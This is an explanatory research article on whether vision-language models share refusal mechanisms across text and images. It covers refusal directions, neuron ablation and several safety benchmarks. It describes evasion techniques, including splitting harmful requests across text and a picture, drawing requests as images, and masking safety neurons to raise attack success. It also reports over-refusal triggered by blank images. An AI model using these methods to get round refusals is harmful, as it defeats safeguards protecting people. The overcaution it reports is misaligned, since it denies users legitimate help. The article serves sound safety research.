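# Whether Vision-Language Models Use the Same Safety Mechanisms for Text and Images, and How to Test It

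## How a vision-language model takes in a picture and refuses a request

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Examples include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen-VL and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Much of the research on how such models work inside uses these because anyone can download their weights. Developers also train vision-language models to refuse, which here means declining a request because it is harmful, not because a photograph is too blurry to answer from. Most refusal training uses text, but pictures can also be harmful, and the mechanism that makes a model refuse a harmful sentence may not be the one that makes it refuse a harmful photograph.

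If a vision-language model uses the same internal parts to refuse text and image requests, a developer who strengthens refusal on text gets much of the benefit on images with little extra work. If the parts differ, work on text leaves refusal weaker on images, and good scores on text-only safety tests give little indication of how much weaker. Testing whether the parts are shared first requires knowing what they are.

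### From pixels to the first word

A user might send a vision-language model a photograph of a bicycle chained to a railing and ask, "How do I get this off without the key?" A typical model processes the image and question with three components in sequence, which *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes as a vision encoder, a projector and a decoder.

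The vision encoder is a neural network that cuts a picture into square patches and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the picture measures 896 by 896 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, which makes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. The encoder's layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing part of a bicycle's chain also carries some information about the rest of the bicycle.

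The projector reduces the number of vectors for each picture and converts them into a form the language model can use. Gemma 3 pools the 4,096 vectors into 256. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of the length the decoder uses. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens.

The decoder is the language model itself. It first converts each text token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector. Visual tokens are already vectors, so they can skip that step. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same series, they enter the context just as word vectors do. For the bicycle, a decoder like Gemma 3's receives 256 visual tokens, about a dozen tokens for the question, and a few formatting markers that show where the user's turn ends and the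 answer should begin.

From here on each position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what a layer does to it as two additions:

x̃ = x + Attention(x at this position and earlier ones)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Nothing overwrites the vector. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result.

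The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel. A head at a given position assigns a weight to every position it can read from, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds that mix to its own position. Heads are the only parts of the decoder that move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, 10,240 of them in the Gemma 3 model above, and each number is the activation of one neuron. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, so the activation sets how much of that vector the neuron adds.

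The model begins its answer from the last input position, which holds the final formatting marker. After the last layer, the decoder converts the vector at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A refusal is probably under way if the most likely first token is the "I" of "I can't help with that", but probably not if it is "Sure". To make a model refuse more reliably, D'Incà and colleagues change its activations only while it generates the first token, reasoning that this token largely determines the rest of the answer.

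The last position contains neither the bicycle nor the question, so attention heads have to copy information about both there. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the heads that copy information about a harmful word also do so for a harmful image.

### Different ways of attaching vision

Many vision-language models began as text models. Developers add a pretrained vision encoder to a trained language model, then continue training on images together with text. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls this late fusion. For example, the Qwen Team built Qwen3-VL on its existing Qwen3 language models. It first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, while holding the encoder and decoder fixed. It then trained all the parts jointly on roughly two trillion more tokens, including text-only data to preserve the model's language ability.

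Early fusion means mixing images and text from the beginning. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Gemma 3's decoder was trained this way, whereas Qwen2-VL's decoder started from the weights of a text-only model. An early-fusion model can still have a separate image encoder. Most Gemma 4 models keep one and leave its weights frozen during pretraining. In the 12-billion-parameter version, a single matrix of 35 million parameters replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder and maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the decoder's vector space (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*).

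The terminology for fusion is not settled. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "early fusion" for models with no independent encoder, and classifies Qwen3-VL as "mid-fusion" although its decoder began as a text model. For refusal, the timing of image training seems more important, because it determines how much the decoder had learned from text alone before it was trained on images.

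Models may be moving toward earlier fusion. Liew and colleagues trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and found that, for a fixed amount of data, early fusion protects performance on text while late fusion favours vision. As the models grew, late fusion's advantage on vision shrank but its disadvantage on text did not. If this holds for models a hundred times larger, which is a long extrapolation, early fusion should become more common, and findings about refusal in late-fusion models may not carry over to early-fusion ones.

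Llama 3.2 Vision instead keeps its image vectors separate from the sequence of text tokens. In certain layers, the text positions read from these vectors through cross-attention, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of the 40 layers in the 11-billion-parameter model use cross-attention. The decoder therefore has no image positions that an experimenter could alter to change what the model gets from a picture. Liu and colleagues had to write a separate adapter for each model family they studied.

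Knowing that a model takes in a picture at more than one entry point is not enough to predict which one most affects its answers. Qwen3-VL uses a scheme named DeepStack, which places visual tokens at the input and also adds features from intermediate layers of the encoder to the first three layers of the decoder. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry point matters by recolouring one object, say from red to blue, at one entry point only and then asking for its colour. In two Qwen3-VL models, recolouring the object at the input changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and recolouring it at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring it at the later entry points changed 63% of the answers, and recolouring it at the input changed 5%. The two designs are not identical, since the original model's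 later entry points carry a higher-resolution view.

### Where refusal comes from

After pretraining, a language model continues text but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it to refuse harmful ones, partly by using example conversations in which the right answer to such a request is a refusal, and partly by showing it pairs of answers and raising the probability of the better one.

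Much of the safety training is done in text, mainly because that data is easier to get. D'Incà and colleagues note that unsafe multimodal data are much harder to collect than unsafe text, so multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model inside them and get little safety training of their own. *MSR-Align* (2025), a project on safety reasoning about images, concluded from its own comparisons that text-only strategies do not generalise well to vision-language models.

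Image-text safety datasets have become more common, but Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContraSafe-VL* that they mostly teach which answer is better for a given image and question, not how the image affects whether the request is safe to answer. Their own dataset has 53,101 examples, including 10,115 pairs in which the wording is identical and only the picture differs, so that one version is safe to answer and the other is not. They made the pairs by editing images both from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, so that a model could not succeed by learning to spot edited pictures. Part of the training then holds the answer fixed and rewards the model for assigning it a higher probability with the picture it belongs to. This gives the model a direct incentive to make refusal depend on the image. A model that learned refusal from text alone has had no such incentive, so if it refuses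 harmful images at all, it does so by generalising.

### The refusal direction

The idea that a single direction in the residual stream governs refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the formatting markers that follow the instruction. For each layer and marker position, they subtracted the average activation over the harmless instructions from the average over the harmful ones. For each model, they kept the resulting vector that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions while changing other behaviour least.

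D'Incà and colleagues tighten the definition slightly. They keep only the harmful prompts that the model in fact refused and the harmless ones that it in fact answered, and they measure at the last input position:

d = μ(refused) − μ(accepted)

Here μ is the mean activation at a given layer. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that refused prompts averaged (5, 2) and accepted prompts (1, 2). Then d = (4, 0). The first number separates the two groups, and the second is irrelevant to refusal. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the subtraction is the same. Both teams recognise a refusal by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is a crude test because a model can decline in other words, or apologise and then comply.

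Because the refused prompts are also the harmful ones, the subtraction cannot by itself separate "this is harmful" from "I will decline". Later work suggests that models represent the two separately, and that one direction is not enough to describe refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different token positions, and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. These results are all for text, so they leave open whether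 a direction computed from text also works on images.

### Three ways to intervene

A direction that separates refused from accepted prompts might be a mere by-product, so researchers intervene on the model and watch what changes.

Ablation neutralises part of a model to see what depends on it. Suppose the model refuses the bicycle question, and an experimenter suspects that a particular attention head is involved. The experimenter replaces that head's output with its average over many ordinary prompts. If the model stops refusing, the refusal depended on the head. Arditi and colleagues applied the same logic to the refusal direction. Neutralising it lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions, so refusal in the models they tested depended on it.

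A refusal that survives ablation is harder to interpret, because the model may normally use the ablated part but be able to refuse without it. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) blocked the route by which a model normally gets an object's identity from the image, and the model still answered correctly by a different route, through the words of the question.

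Steering adds a direction, or strengthens it, and watches behaviour move. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for three benefits of yoga. With the refusal direction added to its activations, the model declined, explaining that yoga could be dangerous. D'Incà and colleagues use a version that depends on the input:

h′ = h + α⟨h, d̂⟩d̂

Here h is the activation, d̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and ⟨h, d̂⟩ is the component of h along d̂. With α = 1 the formula doubles that component, which moves the activation further towards or away from refusal, depending on which way it already leaned. Steering shows that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way, and a large enough push can make a model refuse nearly anything.

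Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Salazar and colleagues gave a model the same question with two different pictures, for instance of two different shapes. They ran the model on the first picture, replaced the activations at chosen positions with those from the second, and measured how far the answer moved towards the second picture's answer. If the probability of that answer is 0.02 with the first picture, 0.98 with the second, and 0.74 with the first picture after patching, the score is (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), or 0.75.

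Qwen3-VL-4B carried information from synthetic images to its answers by different routes, depending on the question. When researchers patched the question's tokens at every layer, answers about which object was shown never followed the patch, but answers about where one object stood relative to another followed it 98% of the time. So the object's identity had stayed in the visual tokens until the last position read it, whereas the spatial relation had already moved into the question's tokens. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object recognition towards the route through the words.

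In most vision-language models, a harmful sentence and a harmful photograph pass through the same decoder, with the same attention heads and neurons, and end at the same last position. The decoder can still use different parts for each input, so the shared architecture doesn't show that one refusal mechanism handles both. On ordinary tasks such as counting and arithmetic, the decoder does seem to use different parts. Nikankin and colleagues found that on average only 18% of the important components were common to the text and image versions of a task. They did not study refusal, so their result doesn't show whether refusal, which is learned mostly from text, uses the same components when the harm is in the picture.

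## What it means for a mechanism to be shared

The 18% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues measured is the share of components that the circuits have in common. Two circuits can do the same job or different jobs whether they share few components or many. When researchers write that a vision-language model shares its safety mechanism between text and images, they may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

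Suppose one user asks in text how to steal a locked bicycle. Another uploads a photograph of someone cutting through a bicycle lock at night and asks the model to list the steps of the activity shown. The second user's text is harmless, so if the model refuses because the request is harmful, the evidence of harm must have come from the photograph.

### Five senses of "shared"

Shared behaviour means only that the model refuses a harmful request whether it is typed or shown in a photograph. Establishing this requires matched text and image inputs, with a harmless version of each, so that an experimenter can check whether refusal rises with harm. Equal refusal rates are not enough, because a model that refuses 60% of harmful typed requests and 60% of harmful photographs may be refusing different kinds of harm in each case, or may refuse most photographs whatever they show.

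Unequal refusal rates can mislead as well. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an uninformative picture made four hosted models refuse more, but lowered the refusal rate of the open model Pixtral-12B by 33 percentage points. The hosted models' moderation can't fully explain this difference, because Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model served the same way as Pixtral-12B, refused more. Adding a picture can therefore change how often a model refuses even if the model has no mechanism for detecting harm in pictures.

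Even perfect agreement between a model's behaviour on text and on images doesn't imply a shared representation. The model might refuse a photograph of a theft because it contains bolt cutters, which happened to appear alongside refusals in training, without representing the theft.

A representation is shared if the decoder encodes harm in the same form whether it arrives as text or as an image. Researchers look for such a form with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Good evidence would be a probe trained only on text that also separates harmful images from harmless ones, together with a test showing that changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's judgement of both kinds of input. If one probe trained on text and another trained on images both work, that shows only that harm can be read from the activations in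 each case. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, also warn that a probe trained to separate harmful from safe content may learn to detect weapons instead. They therefore labelled each input by how the model responded to it, not by its content.

A signal that can be read from the activations may also play no part in the model's decision. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares the direction that detects a behaviour with the direction that controls it. The two nearly coincide for output format but are almost perpendicular for hallucination, at about 83 degrees. The gap depends on the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in two of three models, steering with a probe for "unknown" was almost as strong as steering with the difference between mean activations.

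A model can also use its representation of harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) showed this in three text-only chat models. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied, while activations at the final formatting marker grouped by whether the model refused.

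The researchers then took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "No", though a refusal might also begin that way. So the photograph of the lock and the typed request could raise the harmfulness signal equally while only the typed request raised the refusal signal.

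A shared direction is a single direction in the residual stream that drives refusal for both text and images. To show that a direction is shared, an experimenter would compute it from text alone, neutralise it while the model processes harmful photographs, and check that refusal falls. Strengthening it should also raise refusal of harmful photographs much more than of harmless ones.

Refusals of harmful images are weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless harmless images are tested too. When D'Incà and colleagues strengthened a text-derived direction at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe images. A component common to all images, harmful or not, had already shifted their activations towards refusal. Subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images recovered much of the separation between safe and unsafe images.

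Two directions can also have similar steering effects without being the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) found much the same effect from each of its 11 refusal directions, though the typical cosine similarity between them (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular) was only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. A direction computed from text and one computed from images could likewise both raise refusal and still be different.

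Components are shared if the same attention heads and neurons produce refusals for both text and images. A shared direction doesn't guarantee this, because the residual stream is a sum, and one group of neurons that responds to words can add the same vector to it as another group that responds to pictures. The evidence needed is that neutralising the components found with text lowers refusal of harmful photographs, while neutralising random components does not. Being active for both inputs isn't enough, since every answer uses some of the same components for grammar and formatting.

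How researchers define a safety neuron affects how much sharing they find. Li and colleagues counted a neuron as a safety neuron only if neutralising it alone lowered the probability of refusal more than neutralising ordinary neurons did. In ten models they found 48 to 130 such neurons for text and 0 to 9 for images. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by the size of their contribution on harmful inputs, removed those that ranked equally high on ordinary inputs, and kept the neurons that appeared on all three lists, for text, images and audio. Masking these shared neurons raised the success rate of attacks on a Qwen model from 29.1% to 45.2%, while masking random neurons raised it to 30.4%.

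Both results can be right. A mechanism spread thinly over many neurons would mostly fail the single-neuron test but could still show up when the experimenter masks a whole set. Intersecting the lists also guarantees that whatever remains is common to them, and the size of the effect doesn't show how much of each list the intersection left out.

Shared function means that different components do the same job. Using the same components for text and images doesn't guarantee it, because an attention head's output depends on what the head reads. The same head might carry the word "steal" to the last position for a typed request, but only the darkness of the scene for a request with a photograph. To test for shared function, an experimenter replaces the components that handle text with their counterparts for images and checks whether the model still refuses, using a swap with random components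 as a control. Two circuits that produce the same answer don't necessarily share a function, since they may compute it differently.

### Hard cases

If a model refuses the bicycle-theft request when its words are drawn on a blank image, it is probably reading the words and then applying its text safety mechanism. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads that Qwen2-VL-2B uses to transcribe text from pictures and, separately, the heads it uses to copy a passage out of a long typed document. Between 13 and 17 of the top 20 heads for each task were the same, depending on whether the picture held running text, tables or formulas. Ablating the top 20 copying heads raised the model's transcription error on running text from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is a perfect copy.

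In Qwen3-VL-2B, the lists overlapped about as much, but this was weaker evidence of a common role because ablating the top 20 transcription heads left copying from typed text intact. Ablation damaged copying only when it covered 27 heads, which suggests that the model has spare heads.

The method Steinberg and Gal (2026) use in *Where Vision Becomes Text* could show whether a model's refusal of the drawn request depends on reading, though they did not study refusal. They compared activations on photographs containing written words with activations on the same photographs with the words painted out, and found that most of the difference lay along a few directions. Removing those directions cut reading accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B by up to 69.6 percentage points, while counting improved in most settings. If the same removal stopped a model from refusing the drawn request but not the lock-cutting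 photograph, that would show that only the first refusal depends on reading. The method won't work on every model, because in InternVL3.5 the removal damaged all the visual skills they tested. Until someone runs such a test, drawn words are a poor substitute for harmful images, because they are likely to make the mechanism look more shared than it is.

Another hard case arises when the typed request and the photograph both get the reply "I can't help with that". Neurons that only help produce this phrase will appear on both lists, but they are shared trivially, as they would be for any two refusals. This happens in practice. After neutralising text safety neurons, Li and colleagues measured the fall in refusal with a list of stock phrases and with another model that judged the meaning of each response. If the neurons were responsible for the decision to refuse, both measures should fall by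 similar amounts. The ratio of the judged fall to the stock-phrase fall ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. Near the bottom of that range, a model mostly lost its usual wording but kept refusing in other words. The appended question that Zhao and colleagues used is one way around this problem, because it makes a verdict of "harmful" begin with a different word from a refusal.

If one set of neurons produces refusal of typed requests, a different set produces refusal of photographs, and an experimenter can swap them without loss, the mechanism is shared in function but not in components. A researcher can explain both kinds of refusal in the same way, but a developer is dealing with two mechanisms, because retraining the text neurons leaves the image neurons unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues found something close to this on ordinary tasks, where the parts that process the question and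 produce the answer were mostly different for text and images but interchangeable.

To call the sets disjoint, we need to know how stable each one is. Models have backup neurons that take over when others stop contributing, and the first round of Li and colleagues' search found only 38 to 78% of the text neurons they eventually confirmed. Two searches on text alone might therefore return different lists. Huangfu and colleagues checked this in three models specialised for transcription, and searches on two separate batches of documents agreed on at least 19 of the top 20 heads.

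In the last case, a model refuses the lock-cutting photograph because it first describes the scene in words and then refuses that description. If the description appears in the model's written reasoning, an experimenter can delete the mention of cutting and leave the photograph in place. If the refusal then disappears, the mechanism that refuses is the one for text, and only the describing step is specific to images.

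A description that the model doesn't write out is harder to detect. Nikankin and colleagues found that activations for image tokens come to resemble those for matching words in later layers, but this resemblance doesn't show that the model converts the image into a description. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, it may not refuse. Li and colleagues found that, when given harmful photographs with a neutral question, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time and its reasoning variant only 50.8%. Information about the harm may be lost during reasoning, but the developers may also have trained the two variants to refuse differently.

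### Refusing harm and abstaining for lack of evidence

A model may say "I can't help with that" because a photograph is dark or blurred, even when the request is harmless. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 900 harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. They sorted the responses into attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals on safety grounds and refusals with no clear reason.

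They then computed a refusal direction from other questions of this kind. Strengthening this direction raised the refusal rate by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. In their main comparisons, 43 to 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence, and at most 1.1% of all responses turned into safety refusals. The refusal direction for harm is computed with the same formula, so a direction computed from every picture a model declines to discuss could mostly represent poor evidence.

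Abstaining when an image lacks the necessary evidence can depend on a different set of components. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) masked the diagnostically important region of medical images, so that the right response was "unknown". In each model, it found four to seven late attention heads that still pushed the model towards a definite diagnosis. It calls them "brake" heads because they suppress abstention. Removing them from the medical model Hulu-Med 4B raised the share of "unknown" responses on one benchmark from 37.9% to 65.2%, compared with 45.5% when random heads were removed. The brake heads were also separate from the heads that let misleading text override a correct reading of the image.

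In text, the two kinds of declining are only partly separate. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, refusal of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Conversely, *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) describes safety-trained models that decline to answer even though they have the visual information they need. A test of whether refusal for harm is shared therefore needs clear photographs and a record of the reason for each refusal.

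### Four possible answers

A vision-language model could refuse harmful text and harmful images using the same components from the point where visual tokens enter the decoder. It could instead refuse images using components that play no role in refusing text. It could also first recognise harm with different components for text and images, then use the same components to turn that recognition into refusal. Or it could have a single mechanism that images trigger weakly.

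These answers predict different results for harmful photographs:

| Answer | Neutralise early parts needed to refuse harmful text | Neutralise late parts needed to refuse harmful text | Double the photograph's own component along the text refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly shared | Refusal falls as much as for text | Refusal falls as much as for text | Little change, since refusal is already as high as for text |
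| Wholly separate | No change | No change | No change, since there is nothing to double |
| Separate early, common late | No change | Refusal falls | Refusal rises if the image parts have registered the harm |
| Shared, weakly triggered | Refusal falls from a lower starting point | Refusal falls from a lower starting point | Refusal rises towards the rate for text |

The last column assumes that the experimenter has first subtracted what all pictures have in common.

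Li and colleagues' results fit neither extreme well. Neutralising the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful photographs by about 20 percentage points on average, so refusing those photographs depends on parts of the model that refuse harmful text. But it lowered refusal of harmful written requests by 43 points, and photographs started from a lower refusal rate, so the dependence looks weaker for photographs. These results do not distinguish the two mixed answers, because an early image stage that passes on a faint signal looks the same in the later layers as a shared mechanism that images trigger weakly.

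This difference affects how a developer can fix the model. If the decoder represents the harm in a photograph only weakly, strengthening that signal may be enough to make the model refuse as often as it does for text. If the parts of the model that first process the image don't represent the harm at all, there is no signal to strengthen, and the developer has to train the model on harmful pictures.

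## Refusal of harmful text, harmful pictures and harmful combinations

Before choosing between those repairs, a developer needs to know how much less often a model refuses harm in pictures than harm in text. This is hard to measure because a picture normally comes with a question, and the model may be refusing because of the question. Li and colleagues separated the effects of the picture and the question with the ViSafe-Eval benchmark, which presents each harmful request in 24 versions.

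### One request in 24 versions

They pooled 1,873 harmful requests from two existing collections and filtered them to 992 using quality scores from language models. They then kept only the 472 that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text.

Each harmful request is tested alongside an unrelated harmless question and a neutral question, which tells the model that the image shows an activity and asks for the steps to perform it. Each kind of question comes with eight picture conditions: no picture, a white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request drawn as text in a plain, handwritten or poster style. Most of the harmful scenes came from MM-SafetyBench, an earlier benchmark, and an image generator made the other 102. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal, including responses that gave only warnings or avoided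 the request.

The table gives refusal rates for the most informative of the 24 combinations.

| Question | Picture | Lowest of ten models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 79.2% | 99.6% | 92.6% |
| Harmful request | Harmful scene | 67.8% | 99.5% | 90.9% |
| Unrelated harmless question | None | 0.9% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Unrelated harmless question | Ordinary photograph | 2.2% | 37.1% | 13.9% |
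| Unrelated harmless question | Harmful scene | 3.5% | 41.6% | 18.0% |
| Neutral "list the steps" question | Harmful scene | 10.4% | 93.4% | 65.3% |
| Neutral "list the steps" question | Request drawn as plain text | 61.7% | 100% | 87.5% |

When the question itself was harmful, models refused 68 to 100% of the time whatever the picture. The rates without a picture are high partly because the researchers had discarded requests that several models would answer. Individual models also changed in ways the average doesn't show. Adding a harmful scene lowered refusal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases where it switched to complying, the model mentioned the picture first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with a picture, and even a white square raised its refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6%.

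When a harmless question came with an unrelated picture of a harmful scene, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. This is a poor test of whether a model detects harm in pictures, because answering is usually right. For example, a model can safely give a pancake recipe to a user who attaches a picture of a burglary. The average refusal rate also rose from 2.6% to 13.9% when the picture was an ordinary photograph, and a harmful scene added only another four points.

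The neutral question is a better test because its wording is harmless and never changes, and the model can't answer it without using the picture. A helpful answer is therefore harmful only when the picture is. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% of harmful scenes, while Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained the request written as text, by 6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 51 in the GLM model.

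Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read in the picture. Some of the gap in refusal between pictures of written requests and pictures of scenes may also arise because the scenes contain weaker evidence of harm, even if the model handles both kinds of picture in the same way. A written request states exactly what the user wants, while a scene may leave this unclear. For example, a picture of a man crouching beside a bicycle at night could show a thief or an owner who has lost the key.

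The ambiguity may also explain why the reasoning variant of Qwen3.5-9B refused far fewer harmful scenes than the standard version. The reasoning variant refused 93.9% of drawn requests and the standard version refused 100%, so the reasoning variant mostly refuses less when it has to infer the harm from a scene.

The researchers report results for the neutral question only with harmful scenes and drawn requests, not with harmless scenes. Some of Qwen3.5-9B's 93.4% refusal rate could therefore come from a tendency to refuse to list steps from any picture.

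Whether a model refuses depends on the wording of a harmless question as well as on the picture. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) also rendered 1,200 harmful requests as images of text, but asked models only to describe the image. Refusal rates across 18 models ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. Models answered nearly all harmless rewrites of the same requests. The main exception was Llama 4 Scout, which refused 12.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 20.9% of the harmful images in *DUAL-Bench*, and 78.8% of those in ViSafe-Eval when the question asked for steps. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is large and makes sense, because describing the image mostly repeats the request, while listing the steps carries it out. A model that answers a question about a harmful picture may have detected the harm and classed the answer as acceptable.

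### Requests split between text and a picture

A user can also spread a harmful request over text and a picture so that neither part states it in full. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, using models that accept audio and video as well as text and images. Their dataset, AdvBench-Omni, was built from 520 harmful instructions, each in 11 versions that use one, two or three kinds of input. They added 500 harmless instructions in the same versions.

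For the versions that combine text and an image, GPT-5 split each instruction into a sentence that refers to a picture and the word or phrase shown in the picture. For example, the text might ask how to steal "the thing in the image", and the image would show the word "bicycle" in black on a white background.

The models refused about 97% of instructions given entirely as one type of input, but fewer than 80% of those split across types. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 78.9% of instructions split between text and image, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused only about half of the combined inputs.

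All the images in AdvBench-Omni are drawn text, so the high refusal rate for images shows that these models refuse harmful instructions they can read, but not whether they refuse harmful scenes. The researchers chose drawn text because a generated picture of an instruction rarely means quite the same thing. To check this, they compared the decoder's activations for each version with those for the original text. Similarity stayed above 0.85 in most layers for single-input versions but fell to about 0.6 for generated pictures. This check favours drawn text, since a model that reads the words will produce text-like activations. The lower similarity for generated pictures could mean that their content differs, or that the model processes the same content differently when it is shown as a scene.

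Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in refusal on split instructions to the mixing of input types, regardless of content. But when an instruction is split, the model also has to work out what "the thing in the image" refers to before it can tell that the request is harmful. Separating these explanations requires typing both halves as text, and none of their 11 versions does this. The refusal signal inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was also weaker for split instructions, but that is expected under either explanation.

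Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a small experiment in *VLSBench* that comes close to the missing control. Their benchmark has 2,241 pairs of a picture and a harmless-sounding question, where the harm comes from combining the two. In 200 of the pairs, they replaced the picture with a written caption. Qwen2-VL-7B responded safely, by refusing or by warning the user, to 16.0% of the pairs with the picture and 22.5% with the caption. InternVL2.5-8B did slightly worse with the caption, responding safely to 17.0% with the picture and 11.5% with the caption. Two text-only models that read the captions responded safely to 22.0% and 33.5%.

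So these models mostly missed the harm even when all of it was in text. A caption may leave out the detail that makes a picture dangerous, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in combining the pieces of information. A low refusal rate for harmful combinations is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a separate safety mechanism for pictures.

Larger models did slightly better on the full benchmark. GPT-4o responded safely to 21.4% of the pairs, mostly with warnings, and refused 5.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded safely to 49.8%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

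### The effect of a blank picture

Some of the difference between text and pictures does not depend on what the picture shows. *The Uncontrolled Variable* tested 100 harmless requests that sound harmful, sending each to a model once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. The image was the same file every time, so it could not carry information about any particular request.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the requests without the canvas and 63% with it. The canvas raised the refusal rate from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but barely changed it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. On everyday requests, it changed refusal by at most two percentage points in three of these four models. The canvas seems to lower the threshold at which a model treats a sensitive request as harmful. Consistent with this, Claude answered 18% of the matched harmful requests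 without the canvas and none with it.

The first 100 requests all concerned deception or harassment, so the researchers repeated the test with 300 requests from ten categories and found a larger effect. In the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate rose by 28 to 32 percentage points in three separate runs. Three other open models showed no significant change.

A longer input does not explain the increase. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of plain requests and 47 to 54% of requests padded with neutral filler to about as many tokens as the canvas would add. With canvases of matching size, it refused 73 to 86% of the time, and the largest canvas had the most effect. Colour also had an effect, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refusing 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one. Telling the three affected hosted models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

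A harmful picture differs from a harmful typed request in both the form of the harm and the presence of a picture, so a difference in refusal rates could come from either. If a model becomes more cautious whenever it is given a picture, a high refusal rate for harmful pictures overstates how well it detects harm in them. For a model like Pixtral-12B, which becomes more compliant when given a picture, the refusal rate understates it.

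A harmless control picture separates the two effects, but it is not obvious which one to use. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 76.9% of directly harmful requests in ViSafe-Eval when they came with a harmful scene. That is 14 points below its refusal rate with an ordinary photograph, but only 8 points below its rate with a white square. Even a picture's colour and size can change the result, so using several kinds of harmless picture is more reliable than using one.

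### Training on text and testing on pictures

Training a model on text alone is a stronger behavioural test than measuring its refusal rates as it stands. If the same weights produce refusal of harmful text and harmful pictures, changing those weights through text training should also change how often the model refuses harmful pictures.

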